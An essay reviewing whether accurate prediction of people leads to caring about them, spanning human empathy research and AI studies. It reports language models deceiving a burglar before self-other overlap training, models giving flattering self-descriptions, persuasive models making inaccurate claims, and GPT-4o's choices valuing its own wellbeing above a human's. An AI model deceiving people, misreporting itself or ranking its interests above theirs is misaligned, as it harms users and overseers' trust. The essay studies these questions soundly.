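According to Eyal and colleagues, perspective-taking makes people rely less on their own point of view, but what they rely on instead isn't necessarily more accurate. Married people tend to have similar attitudes, for example, so a husband may do better by assuming his wife agrees with him than by trying to imagine how she differs. Sharing an experience with someone doesn't guarantee understanding either. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) report in *Different faces of empathy* that feeling similar to another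 person can make it harder to recognise that person's negative emotions.

Studies of perspective-taking change what people pay attention to and how hard they try to see another's point of view. They don't test predictive accuracy, and people can try hard and still be wrong. When perspective-taking makes someone kinder or more selfish, better prediction may have nothing to do with it. The experiments suggest that the effect of thinking about another's mind depends heavily on the relationship, since the same effort that helps people cooperate can make rivals more suspicious and ruthless.

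Some of that suspicion is mistaken. Eyal and colleagues note that people who took their opponents' perspective in the 2006 experiments overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. A machine that predicted accurately wouldn't make this error. If it were fishing alongside the teacher and foresaw that she would keep to a modest catch, it wouldn't need to take extra fish to protect itself. But it could also exploit her restraint, as a selfish player exploits an unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

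## Individual differences: whether better mind readers care more

Other psychologists have measured how accurately people already read minds, without asking them to take someone's perspective, and tested whether better mind readers treat others better. If predicting the schoolteacher well were enough to make a machine care about her, we would expect people who are better at reading minds to be kinder.

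### Children's mind reading and kindness

In a typical test for young children, a boy in a story puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. The child being tested then has to say where the boy will look for it. A child who answers "the cupboard" hasn't taken the boy's false belief into account.

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) pooled 76 studies that compared children's mind reading with how much they helped, comforted or cooperated with others. The correlation was 0.19 among 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. It was about as strong for tests of understanding thoughts as for tests of understanding feelings, and slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

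A correlation of 0.19 is weak. Mind reading accounts for less than 4% of the variation in children's kindness. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a child who reads minds better than average has about a 56% chance of also being kinder than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The true relationship may be stronger, because measurement errors weaken correlations. If only 60% of the variation in each score reflected real differences between children, the true correlation would be about 0.32, and the chance would rise to 60%.

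The relationship may also change as children grow up. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, an experimenter asked children and adolescents to do an extra task and told them they could skip it. Better mind readers were more helpful among the children but less helpful among the adolescents. Perhaps the adolescents who were better at reading minds could tell that the experimenter wouldn't mind if they said no.

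### Guessing what adults are thinking

The American psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test mind reading in adults, an ability psychologists call empathic accuracy. Researchers film someone in conversation, then play her the film and stop it at certain points so she can report what she was thinking and feeling. Other people, who either watch the film or took part in the conversation, guess her thoughts and feelings at the same points. Independent judges rate how closely the guesses match her reports.

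In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) collected 79 papers that used some version of this method. Fourteen of them also measured something that might count as good for another person, such as supporting a partner, counselling effectively or being less aggressive. In 13 of these, more accurate people treated others better, and in the other, they blamed others more.

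Hodges and colleagues are wary of this evidence, although it seems strong. They defined good outcomes very broadly and didn't try to find every relevant study, and many of the results held only under certain conditions, such as for men but not for women. Researchers have also tended to study people with a reason to care. Of the 79 papers, 24 were about romantic couples, and others were about counsellors and caregivers. Con artists also benefit from knowing what their victims think, but there are few studies of people using accuracy to do harm, partly because it is hard to design an ethical experiment that lets volunteers do so.

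Some studies have measured accuracy about emotions in other ways. Among 211 undergraduates, those who were better at detecting negative emotions were more likely to help someone who seemed to need it. The link between helping and accuracy about positive emotions was not statistically significant. In *Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?*, 1,126 students in Canada took tests of emotion recognition. Those who did better had more satisfying relationships, according to both the students and people who knew them, and differences in general cognitive ability didn't explain this. But people can have satisfying relationships because they are charming, so this is only indirect evidence that those who recognize emotions better care more about others.

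### Bullies who understand their victims

In 1999, the psychologists Sutton, Smith and Swettenham argued that children who lead bullying can be good mind readers, since spreading rumours about a classmate or turning her friends against her takes some understanding of what other children think. This challenged the earlier view of bullies as strong but simple-minded children who didn't realise how much they hurt others. The psychologists' own tests supported their argument, but later studies had mixed results.

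*Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates of the Six Bullying Roles* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) pooled 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. On average, bullies were about as good as others at mind reading but scored lower on empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22. Children who defended victims scored higher on both mind reading and empathy, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

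The bullies' lower empathy scores included cognitive empathy, which is much the same as mind reading. The difference from their mind-reading scores may arise because researchers mostly used questionnaires for empathy and tests with right answers for mind reading. A boy may say he finds it hard to understand how others feel but do well when tested. Other research has found that people's descriptions of their own empathy are a poor guide to their scores on such tests. The questionnaires may partly measure whether people bother to think about others' feelings.

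### Psychopathy

People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a tendency to manipulate others, are on average slightly worse at mind reading. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of −0.13. By the same calculation as for the children, someone with above-average psychopathic traits has about a 46% chance of being an above-average mind reader. Song and colleagues suggest that some manipulators may rely on shallow flattery without really understanding the people they flatter.

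A larger analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. It compared cognitive empathy with affective empathy, the emotional response to what others feel. In the table, a negative effect size means a group scored lower than its comparison group.

| Group | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
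| People higher in psychopathy | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.11 | −0.43 |

People higher in psychopathy were weaker in both understanding and feeling, but the gap in feeling was nearly twice as large. The antisocial groups had more trouble with understanding, which suggests that some people may harm others partly because they misread them. Imuta, Song and colleagues cite studies in which aggressive children often mistook harmless intentions for hostile ones.

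Callousness may even protect people from some errors in mind reading. Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, tested 92 healthy adults with a film about social situations. Those who scored higher on meanness were less likely to read too much into what the characters were thinking.

People with psychopathic traits may be able to read minds when they try, but do it less automatically. Psychologists have tested this with a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, some behind the figure's back. People usually find it harder to say how many dots they can see when the figure sees a different number. In 2018, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers found that the figure's view interfered less with the answers of highly psychopathic prisoners, although these prisoners could take its perspective when asked.

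It is unclear how far this task measures mind reading. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes a study in which arrows and coloured blocks also interfered with people's answers, though less than a human figure did. The figure may therefore interfere partly by directing people's attention to one side of the room. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* found that even people without psychopathy didn't automatically take the figure's perspective in an easier version of the task.

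If Drayton and her colleagues are right, a swindler may work out a lonely widower's feelings when he wants the widower's money, but not think about them otherwise. A machine that constantly predicts the teacher wouldn't overlook her feelings in this way, but it could still give them no weight.

Brain scans also suggest that two people can reach the same answer about someone's feelings in different ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two studies in which people with psychopathic or callous traits judged feelings as well as others did but showed unusual brain activity. In one, callous adolescents with conduct problems had a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The scans couldn't show whether the weaker response occurred while they were working out what a cartoon character felt or when they first saw the cartoon.

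### Autism

Psychologists often describe autism as the reverse of psychopathy, because many autistic people have trouble with mind reading but still care about others. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did about as well as other boys at working out what people thought, but reported less concern for victims of aggression. The autistic boys found it harder to work out what people thought, but reported about as much concern for victims as other boys.

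One objection to this account is that both people contribute to a misunderstanding, which the sociologist Damian Milton calls the "double empathy problem". An autistic woman may misread her colleagues, but they may misread her just as badly, and nobody concludes that they can't read minds. If researchers test only how well she understands people who aren't autistic, they may mistake a difference between two kinds of people for a defect in one of them.

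A second objection is that some of the difficulty may come from alexithymia (trouble identifying one's own emotions). It is more common in autistic people than in others, but many autistic people don't have it. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that alexithymia contributed separately from psychopathic traits to how strongly the 110 adults studied in *Dissecting empathy* shared others' feelings. Researchers who don't measure alexithymia may therefore attribute its effects to autism.

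Evidence that autistic people's concern is intact also depends heavily on self-report. The autistic boys in the 2010 study said they cared about victims, which is weaker evidence than seeing them help someone. Still, it would be odd to distrust only the autistic boys' answers, since the evidence that callous boys lack concern comes from the same kind of question.

### Doctors and the sight of pain

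Physicians see a lot of pain and learn to predict what will hurt. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* describes a brain-imaging study in which physicians and non-physicians watched videos of a needle pricking someone's hand or foot, or a cotton bud touching it. When they saw the needle, the non-physicians showed activity in brain regions involved in feeling pain, while the physicians showed activity in regions involved in attention and self-control instead.

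*How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* describes a later study that recorded the brain's electrical activity while people watched the same videos. Non-physicians showed both an early and a late response to the sight of pain, but physicians showed neither. This could mean that physicians control their feelings almost immediately so that they can concentrate on the patient, or that the feelings no longer arise. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Medical Professional Knowledge on Empathy for Pain*, say that the reason for the weaker response is still in dispute.

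Under either interpretation, physicians may still care about their patients. A surgeon can want her patient to recover without wincing at the incision, and she would find it hard to operate if she felt every cut. These studies measured reactions to a few seconds of video, not how much effort physicians would make to help someone. A needle may also bother physicians less because they know it does little harm.

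A weaker reaction could still be bad for patients if it makes physicians underestimate their pain. Some studies have found that medical practitioners are less accurate at recognising expressions of pain. In *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network and ventral striatum*, more senior medical students saw less pain in people's faces than junior students did. But the most senior students gave about the same ratings as people with no medical education, while the most junior gave higher ones, so new students may be unusually alert to pain and gradually return to normal. If physicians do become worse at reading pain, they aren't an example of people who care less because they predict better.

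### Caring as a cause of accuracy

Caring about someone can help people read that person more accurately. Hodges and colleagues think that people try harder to read others when it matters to them, and that kind people try when they have a chance to be kind. Other motives can also improve accuracy. In one of the first studies to use Ickes's method, people were more accurate about the thoughts of those they found attractive. A saleswoman who wants her commission may also listen carefully to a customer.

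Motives can also make people less accurate. Hodges and colleagues describe a study in which people listened to their partners discuss how attractive someone else was. Listeners were worse at reading their partners' thoughts when the discussion threatened their relationship, perhaps because they preferred not to know.

A third factor may also cause both accuracy and kindness. A child with good language skills may find it easier to follow the story about the chocolate, and also know what to say to a friend who is crying. *False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability Mediate the Relationship between Emotion Comprehension and Prosocial Orientation* reports that language ability helps explain why preschoolers who understand emotions are more inclined to help. Adults may find it easier to understand and to like people who resemble them. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* suggests that helping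 may also improve understanding, because children who help others may get more practice at understanding them.

Mind reading and concern are therefore only weakly related in humans, and it is unclear how much of the relationship comes from accuracy making people kinder. These results are also hard to apply to a much better predictor. Adults tested with Ickes's method do better than chance but not impressively well, and Hodges and colleagues doubt that some people are consistently much better at it than others. No one has tested a person anywhere near as accurate as such a predictor, so the children's correlation of 0.19 can't be safely extrapolated to it. If the correlation held at every level of accuracy, someone 50 standard deviations above average in mind reading would be expected to be 9.5 standard deviations above average in kindness, which is kinder than any human who has ever lived.

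The machine would also lack one of the main reasons that mind reading and caring are connected in humans. Reading someone's mind takes effort, so people save it for those who matter to them, such as a wife, a patient or a customer. If the machine can predict the teacher, her brother and everyone else in their town with hardly any effort, it doesn't need to care about them first.

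## AI systems: how well they predict people and how they treat them

Current AI systems can predict the behavior of thousands of strangers at little expense, but none is nearly as accurate as the machine that foresees the schoolteacher's week. Researchers have tested how well these systems predict people's choices in laboratory games, survey answers, and news events. They have also studied, mostly in separate work, how AI systems treat the people they deal with.

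### Choices in psychology experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Many of the experiments were simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

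The team tested Centaur on participants whose choices it hadn't trained on. Given a person's earlier choices in a game, it assigned their actual next choice a probability of about 64% on average, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models of each task and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These are geometric means, so a few actual choices given very low probabilities lower them sharply. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It still did better when the game had a third slot machine, or when a story about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets. But even in very simple games, it left a lot of human behaviour unpredicted.

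Predicting one choice at a time also seems easier than imitating a series of them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a game in which the better option changes without warning, and in some simulated runs Centaur never switched. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for discovering theories about a task close to its training data, but suggests they would be less useful for tasks further from that data.

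Critics also dispute what Centaur's success shows about how it works. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's makers take its match with human behaviour as a sign that it shares something with human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced them. If so, Centaur resembles Nozick's Martians, who predict what the stockbroker will do without thinking of him as wanting anything.

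Binz and colleagues report some evidence on the other side. The extra training made Centaur's internal activity more predictive of people's brain activity, although it wasn't trained for that. In a game about predicting other players, Centaur predicted human players more accurately (64%) than artificial ones (35%), as human participants also do. However, a model that imitates people's choices should also reproduce their failures, whatever goes on inside it.

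### Predicting particular people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the teacher's case than the slot machines did, because it predicts people from their own accounts of their lives. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, families, work and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. In the current version of the study, the team gave this material to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as each person would.

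The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans' lives and attitudes. The simulations' input never included the person's answer to the question being predicted.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
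| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations seems to come close to people's own consistency, but always choosing the most common answer would earn much of the same score. The simulation closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between that method and asking the person again. An earlier version of the study became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. On the current figures, always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by that measure.

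Demographic details hardly improved the predictions. Simulations built from them agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time.

A simpler statistical method, which combined demographic details with answers to other survey questions, did about as well as the best simulation. It got 72.6% right, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The method does not represent people as wanting or fearing anything, so a system can match a good language model at predicting survey answers without taking Dennett's intentional stance.

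The simulations were worst at predicting the games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. An interview didn't help here, and no simulation did better than assuming everyone would behave like the average participant. The predicted choices were closer than people's real ones to what would earn a player the most money. An AI system that underestimated the teacher's generosity in this way might protect itself against her for no reason, as the suspicious fishers and bakers did.

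### Newer models, and forecasts of world events

Several teams have since trained models on a wider range of evidence about people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists Be.FM, Socrates and HumanLLM, which add research literature, large surveys and social media to the laboratory data. But specialised training doesn't always make a model better at predicting individuals. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on this task. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, came first and Centaur came 18th, though Centaur came second at reproducing the range of answers across a whole population. The best model correctly predicted only 49% of missing answers on a personality questionnaire, even when it could see all the person's other answers.

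A more recent paper, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Chiron was the most accurate model in the paper's comparison. It got 50.4% of its predictions about individuals right, averaged over 29 kinds of data, compared with 39% to 42% for three leading general-purpose models. On four kinds of data that its makers left out of its prediction training, it got 39.1% right. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Park and colleagues, because a question with two possible answers is easier to guess than one with five.

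Unlike Centaur, Chiron was also trained to estimate 109 psychological characteristics, including anxiety, depression and self-esteem. In one demonstration, its makers changed three habits in a person's notes from disorganised to organised. Chiron's estimate of the person's conscientiousness rose, and so did its prediction of how much they would enjoy keeping employee records, from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. So a system that predicts people can also represent a good deal about their minds. One of Chiron's tasks is to work out from someone's everyday tweets which mental health condition they have. The same information could let a doctor offer help or a swindler choose a victim.

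Forecasting world events is a different skill, and AI systems are much closer to the best humans at it. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes another Metaculus comparison, in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

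A forecaster can predict an election from polls without knowing how any particular person will vote, because unexpected individual votes partly cancel out. Predicting which job the teacher will take is harder because no one else's choices offset hers, and much of the evidence is in her head or in private conversations. The contest results therefore don't show that an AI system could predict her week.

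### Better mind reading and the people who use it

If understanding people made AI systems treat them better, then improving a chatbot's theory of mind, its ability to infer what people think, should benefit its users. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with two older language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They tried four methods. Two changed only the instructions, telling the model to take the user's perspective or to think ahead about what might happen. The other two trained the model further on stories about what characters believe. All four raised scores on the usual theory-of-mind tests, which resemble the story about the boy and his chocolate.

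The improvement didn't carry over to practical tasks. No method produced a statistically significant gain when the models helped simulated users with maths, physics, moral questions, programming or editing, and one method made Llama significantly worse at physics.

The results in counselling and emotional support were better but mixed. The instructions to think ahead raised GPT-4o's average score on one set of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58 out of 10, with gains in empathy, safety and ethics. Training Llama on the stories, however, lowered its ethics score. The largest drop, from 5.92 to 5.52, was in a model that also became slightly better at listening and empathy.

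I doubt that Llama's ethics scores dropped because it got better at mind reading. The two methods that changed only its instructions didn't significantly lower them. Further training on a narrow set of puzzles can weaken habits that a model learned earlier, so the puzzles may have weakened some of Llama's training as a careful assistant. To check, researchers could train another copy for just as long on puzzles that have nothing to do with minds.

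Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to talk to the models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and rank the replies. The participants showed no significant preference for the models with better theory of mind. The improvement may have been too small to notice. In one example, a user mentions taking photos at an art gallery. The ordinary model offers to answer any questions, while the improved ones guess what the user might want to ask, which some people would like and others would find presumptuous.

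The study measured how useful and pleasant the replies were, not how much weight the models gave to anyone's interests. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) similarly separates an agent's accuracy about others from what it then does. Gurney's model is meant to help an AI system decide when working out someone's thoughts is worth the effort. Its inputs include how complex the conflict is and whether each side knows things the other doesn't, but not the other person's welfare.

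### Personal data and persuasion

Information about a person can also help an AI system change their mind. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. The odds that participants moved toward their opponent's side were 81% higher with GPT-4 when it had these details than with a human who didn't. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans.

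In a much larger study the same year, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the conversation to the participant increased the change in opinion by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence, had much larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a system can mislead people even with little information about them.

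The 81% comes from comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, while Hackenburg's team compared AI conversations with and without personal data, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Still, the larger study makes it hard to believe that a short profile gives a chatbot great power over someone.

A short profile also predicts a person poorly. In the study by Park and colleagues, predictions from demographic details were barely better than always choosing the most common answer. So these experiments may show only that a bad model of a person does little to help persuade her. The machine that can predict the teacher's reaction to every possible remark has a far better model, and nobody has tested anything like it.

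In both studies, the researchers chose which side the AI argued for. Using someone's profile to win the debate therefore doesn't show that the AI cares less about that person, just as cross-examining a witness doesn't show that a barrister wishes him ill.

### Building concern into the model of another person

Some researchers have tried to make an AI system's understanding of others affect its goals. In 2019, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman did this with agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent ordinarily learns how good each situation is for itself. Theirs also estimated how good it would be for itself to be in another agent's position, and added this to the value of its choice. In two simple grid worlds, this reduced the harm the agent did to others while pursuing its own goal.

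As with the welfare weight in the shop example, the designers added this term and chose its size, so the agent's concern for others didn't come from learning to predict them. The method can also fail when others' needs differ from the agent's. A machine that doesn't sleep would rate the teacher's sleepless night as harmless if it judged by the effect on itself. Better prediction would help here, because the machine could use her likely feelings instead of its own.

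Later, in 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues proposed that a model might deceive people less if it represented them more like it represents itself. They gave language models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or someone else, and trained the models to have similar internal activity for both. This "self-other overlap" resembles a suggestion by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that a system might model others with the circuits it uses to model itself.

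In their main test, a burglar asks which of two rooms to enter, one with a cheap object and the other with an expensive one. Mistral 7B, a small language model, misdirected him 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. Two larger models deceived him every time before the training, and 9.3% and 2.7% of the time afterwards. After the training, the models could still tell their own knowledge from someone else's in a simple story.

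The team counted helping a burglar as an improvement. That is odd, but they wanted to measure deception, and a model that lies to burglars might also lie to its users. The test is weak evidence about concern, because someone can lie to a burglar out of concern for the householder, or answer him truthfully without caring about anyone. The training sentences also resembled the test, so the models may just have learned to answer a question about the burglar as if it were about themselves.

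Another difficulty is that a system has to keep people's wishes apart from its own to predict them well. The teacher wants to live near her mother, for example, and a system with no mother has to predict that wish without sharing it. Training that blurs the two sets of wishes could make its predictions worse, and if developers kept rewarding accurate prediction, the system might learn to separate them again. Whatever makes the teacher's good matter to the system would have to survive that change, and Carauleanu's team didn't measure it separately.

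### Measuring how much weight a model gives to people

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' values by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculating which values would best explain the choices. More capable models chose more consistently, as if they had a definite set of values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as much as lives in others, and valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

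Greater consistency doesn't show whether capable models give people more or less weight, since a model could consistently value everyone equally or value no one. The study also compared models by general capability, not by how accurately they predict people. And a model's choices between hypothetical outcomes may not match its conduct. GPT-4o, for example, will still patiently help an American with her tax return.

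No study appears to have varied how accurately an AI system predicts people and then measured how much weight it gives to their interests. Gong and colleagues came closest, but they changed the models' skill at inferring mental states only slightly and measured the quality of the models' replies instead.

### Why considerate replies don't reveal an attitude

Suppose the teacher tells a chatbot that she is too worried about her brother to sleep, and it replies kindly. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare replies and then rewarding the model for producing replies like the ones they prefer, and people tend to prefer kind ones. A kind reply could therefore come from a model that cares about the teacher or from one that has only learned which replies earn a reward.

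Asking a chatbot whether it cares about people isn't enough to show whether it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The descriptions mostly fitted AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. Asking a model about itself in the first person made its answers more flattering but no more specific to that model.

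Training can also create a misleading link between kindness and accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that when leading chatbots judged people's personalities from their writing, the chatbots' scores varied only about 40% as much as people's ratings of themselves. They blame this partly on training that rewards socially desirable answers. If they are right, the training that makes a chatbot considerate may also make it worse at telling people apart. A comparison of today's chatbots might therefore find that kinder ones predict people less well, even if predicting people has no effect on concern.

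Park and colleagues' interviews could provide a better test. A model could receive either a participant's demographic details or their interview and survey answers, with the latter raising its accuracy on survey questions from about 60% to 73%. It would then divide some money between that participant and a goal of its own. Reading someone's life story might make a model more generous for reasons unrelated to accuracy, just as clinicians felt more for patients whose life histories they had read. A third version would therefore give the model only the forecasts of the simpler statistical method, which are almost as accurate but contain no story. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on a copy of the model that was never trained to be considerate.

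## Forecasts about superhuman AI: arguments for care and for indifference

Ilya Sutskever, who started the AI company SSI, has suggested why an AI system might care about people even if nobody trained it to. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said he wants companies to build AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. As evidence he points to human empathy for animals, which he thinks exists because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves". He says people do this because it is the most efficient way to model others.

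Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A superhuman AI will need to predict people and other sentient beings.
2. The most efficient way to predict another mind is to use the circuits that model one's own.
3. The AI will use the most efficient way.
4. The AI has good and bad states of its own, which it tries to reach or avoid.
5. An agent that represents another's suffering with the circuits it uses for its own will want to relieve that suffering.

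Sutskever says that people still have to achieve AI that cares for sentient life, not that it will arise unaided. But if all five premises are true, an AI that learned to predict the schoolteacher would also acquire at least the beginnings of concern for her.

### How people predict one another

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people predict others by using their own minds as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* compares the two main answers to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can apply aerodynamic theory to the plane's specifications, or she can build a model of the plane and see what it does. On the first view, called theory-theory, people have a largely unconscious theory of minds, with principles such as "someone who wants something will usually do what she believes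 will get it". On the second view, called simulation theory, people need no such theory because their own minds serve as the model.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes simulation in three stages. A chess player imagines having her opponent's beliefs and goals, and lets her own decision-making produce a move. She then looks inward to recognise the result as a decision, and attributes that decision to her opponent. Robert Gordon, another simulation theorist, thinks she doesn't need to look inward. She can consider the board while imagining that she is the opponent, rather than herself in the opponent's chair.

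Simulation theory explains why people so often assume that others know what they know, since it takes effort to set one's own knowledge aside. More direct evidence comes from people with Huntington's, a brain disease. They have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they still know what disgust is. But they can recognise it from other visual clues, so feeling disgust can't be the only way to detect it. Most researchers now think people use both simulation and theory.

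Daniel Dennett objected that simulation implicitly relies on theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on his knowledge of physics. Goldman and the philosopher Jane Heal replied that people, unlike bridges, are similar enough to one another for simulation to work without a theory. They conceded that a system does need a theory to simulate something radically different from itself. This limits Sutskever's argument, because if an AI's mind works very differently from the teacher's, it can't find out what she will do just by running its own.

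Sutskever also mentions mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers first found them in macaque monkeys. Brain imaging suggests that humans have a similar network, according to *Mirror Neurons and Pain*, a 2026 review. But it is doubtful that this network does much to help people work out what others are thinking. Heyes and Catmur report in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* that these brain areas help people distinguish types of grip, but not understand why someone is reaching for a cup.

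Heyes also thinks that people acquire mirror neurons through experience. In BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, she explains that they form when someone repeatedly performs an action while seeing it, as a baby does when a parent copies her. It is therefore easy to create them or stop them from mirroring. An AI might acquire something similar, and *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) reports such patterns in small neural networks. However, a circuit that responds to two agents doing the same thing can exist without any concern for either of them.

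### Whether an AI would use itself as the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that people use their own brains to predict others because nobody could work out how a brain behaves from scratch in one lifetime, but everyone has a brain that behaves much like other people's. An AI that understood minds in general could build a separate model of a person, using different algorithms, and keep it apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky suggests that the person would seem to the AI like a machine with levers, some of which produce coins while others fire a bullet. The AI would have to pull the levers in the right order, but it would have no more sympathy for the person than Nozick's Martians have for the stockbroker.

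In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge gives a reason to expect more overlap between an agent's concepts of itself and of others. An agent that kept them entirely separate would need one concept of pain for itself and another for everyone else. He estimates that this would take at least twice as much storage and data. An AI with enormous resources could easily meet those requirements, so the efficiency argument is weaker for such an AI than for a brain. The AI could still use the saved resources for other things, but it would give them up if a separate model predicted people much better.

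The circuits might also overlap because of the order in which an AI learns. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, a speculative forum post, proposes that humans built their models of themselves out of circuits that had evolved to predict other apes. An AI trained on human writing learns a great deal about people before it has much reason to model itself, so it might likewise build its model of itself from the circuits it uses to predict them. This could happen even if the AI were very unlike a person, but it might then represent itself as having feelings it doesn't have. If it used the same circuits to represent the teacher's sleepless night and its own tiredness, but was never tired, the overlap would give it no reason to want her to sleep.

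### From a shared representation to a motive

If the AI does have bad states of its own, and represents the teacher's in the same way, Millidge argues that it might come to want to help her. An agent can't experience every situation, so it learns a "reward model", which estimates how good or bad a new situation will be for it. If "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have similar representations, the reward model may give both a low score. The agent will then try to prevent her pain as well as its own, even though its original goals were selfish. Millidge thinks this is why empathy is so common among mammals. He cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if this shocked another rat.

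Steven Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that an agent would soon learn to tell the two situations apart. Tofu looks like feta, so a child who loves tofu may look forward to her first taste of feta. Once she has tasted it, she judges feta separately. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but watching doesn't feel like being hugged, so the baby's brain should correct its estimate. Byrnes agrees that thoughts about one's own happiness and another person's will always overlap somewhat, but he denies that this is enough for a lasting motive unless evolution has added a mechanism that stops the correction.

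Millidge answered this objection when Byrnes first raised it. He said that people do often lose empathy with experience, and that where they keep it, the brain may have a further mechanism that uses the signal. For example, it might turn a friend's happiness into pleasure and an enemy's into displeasure. But if lasting concern needs such a mechanism, an AI won't necessarily have it. Sutskever says in the same interview that evolution made people care about their social standing, and that he knows of no satisfactory explanation of how.

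Better prediction could even weaken the kind of concern Millidge describes. That concern begins when an agent fails to distinguish another's pain from its own, and a machine that predicts the teacher almost perfectly is unlikely to confuse the two. Millidge thinks more powerful models may tend to be more empathetic, but he acknowledges that they may also make finer distinctions.

The concern would last if the teacher's welfare predicted the AI's own rewards, for instance because developers kept rewarding it for helping her. But the concern would then come from the rewards rather than from predicting her. Millidge thinks only that some accidental concern for humans could give developers a starting point, which they would have to strengthen by training. Self-other overlap training is an attempt at something like this.

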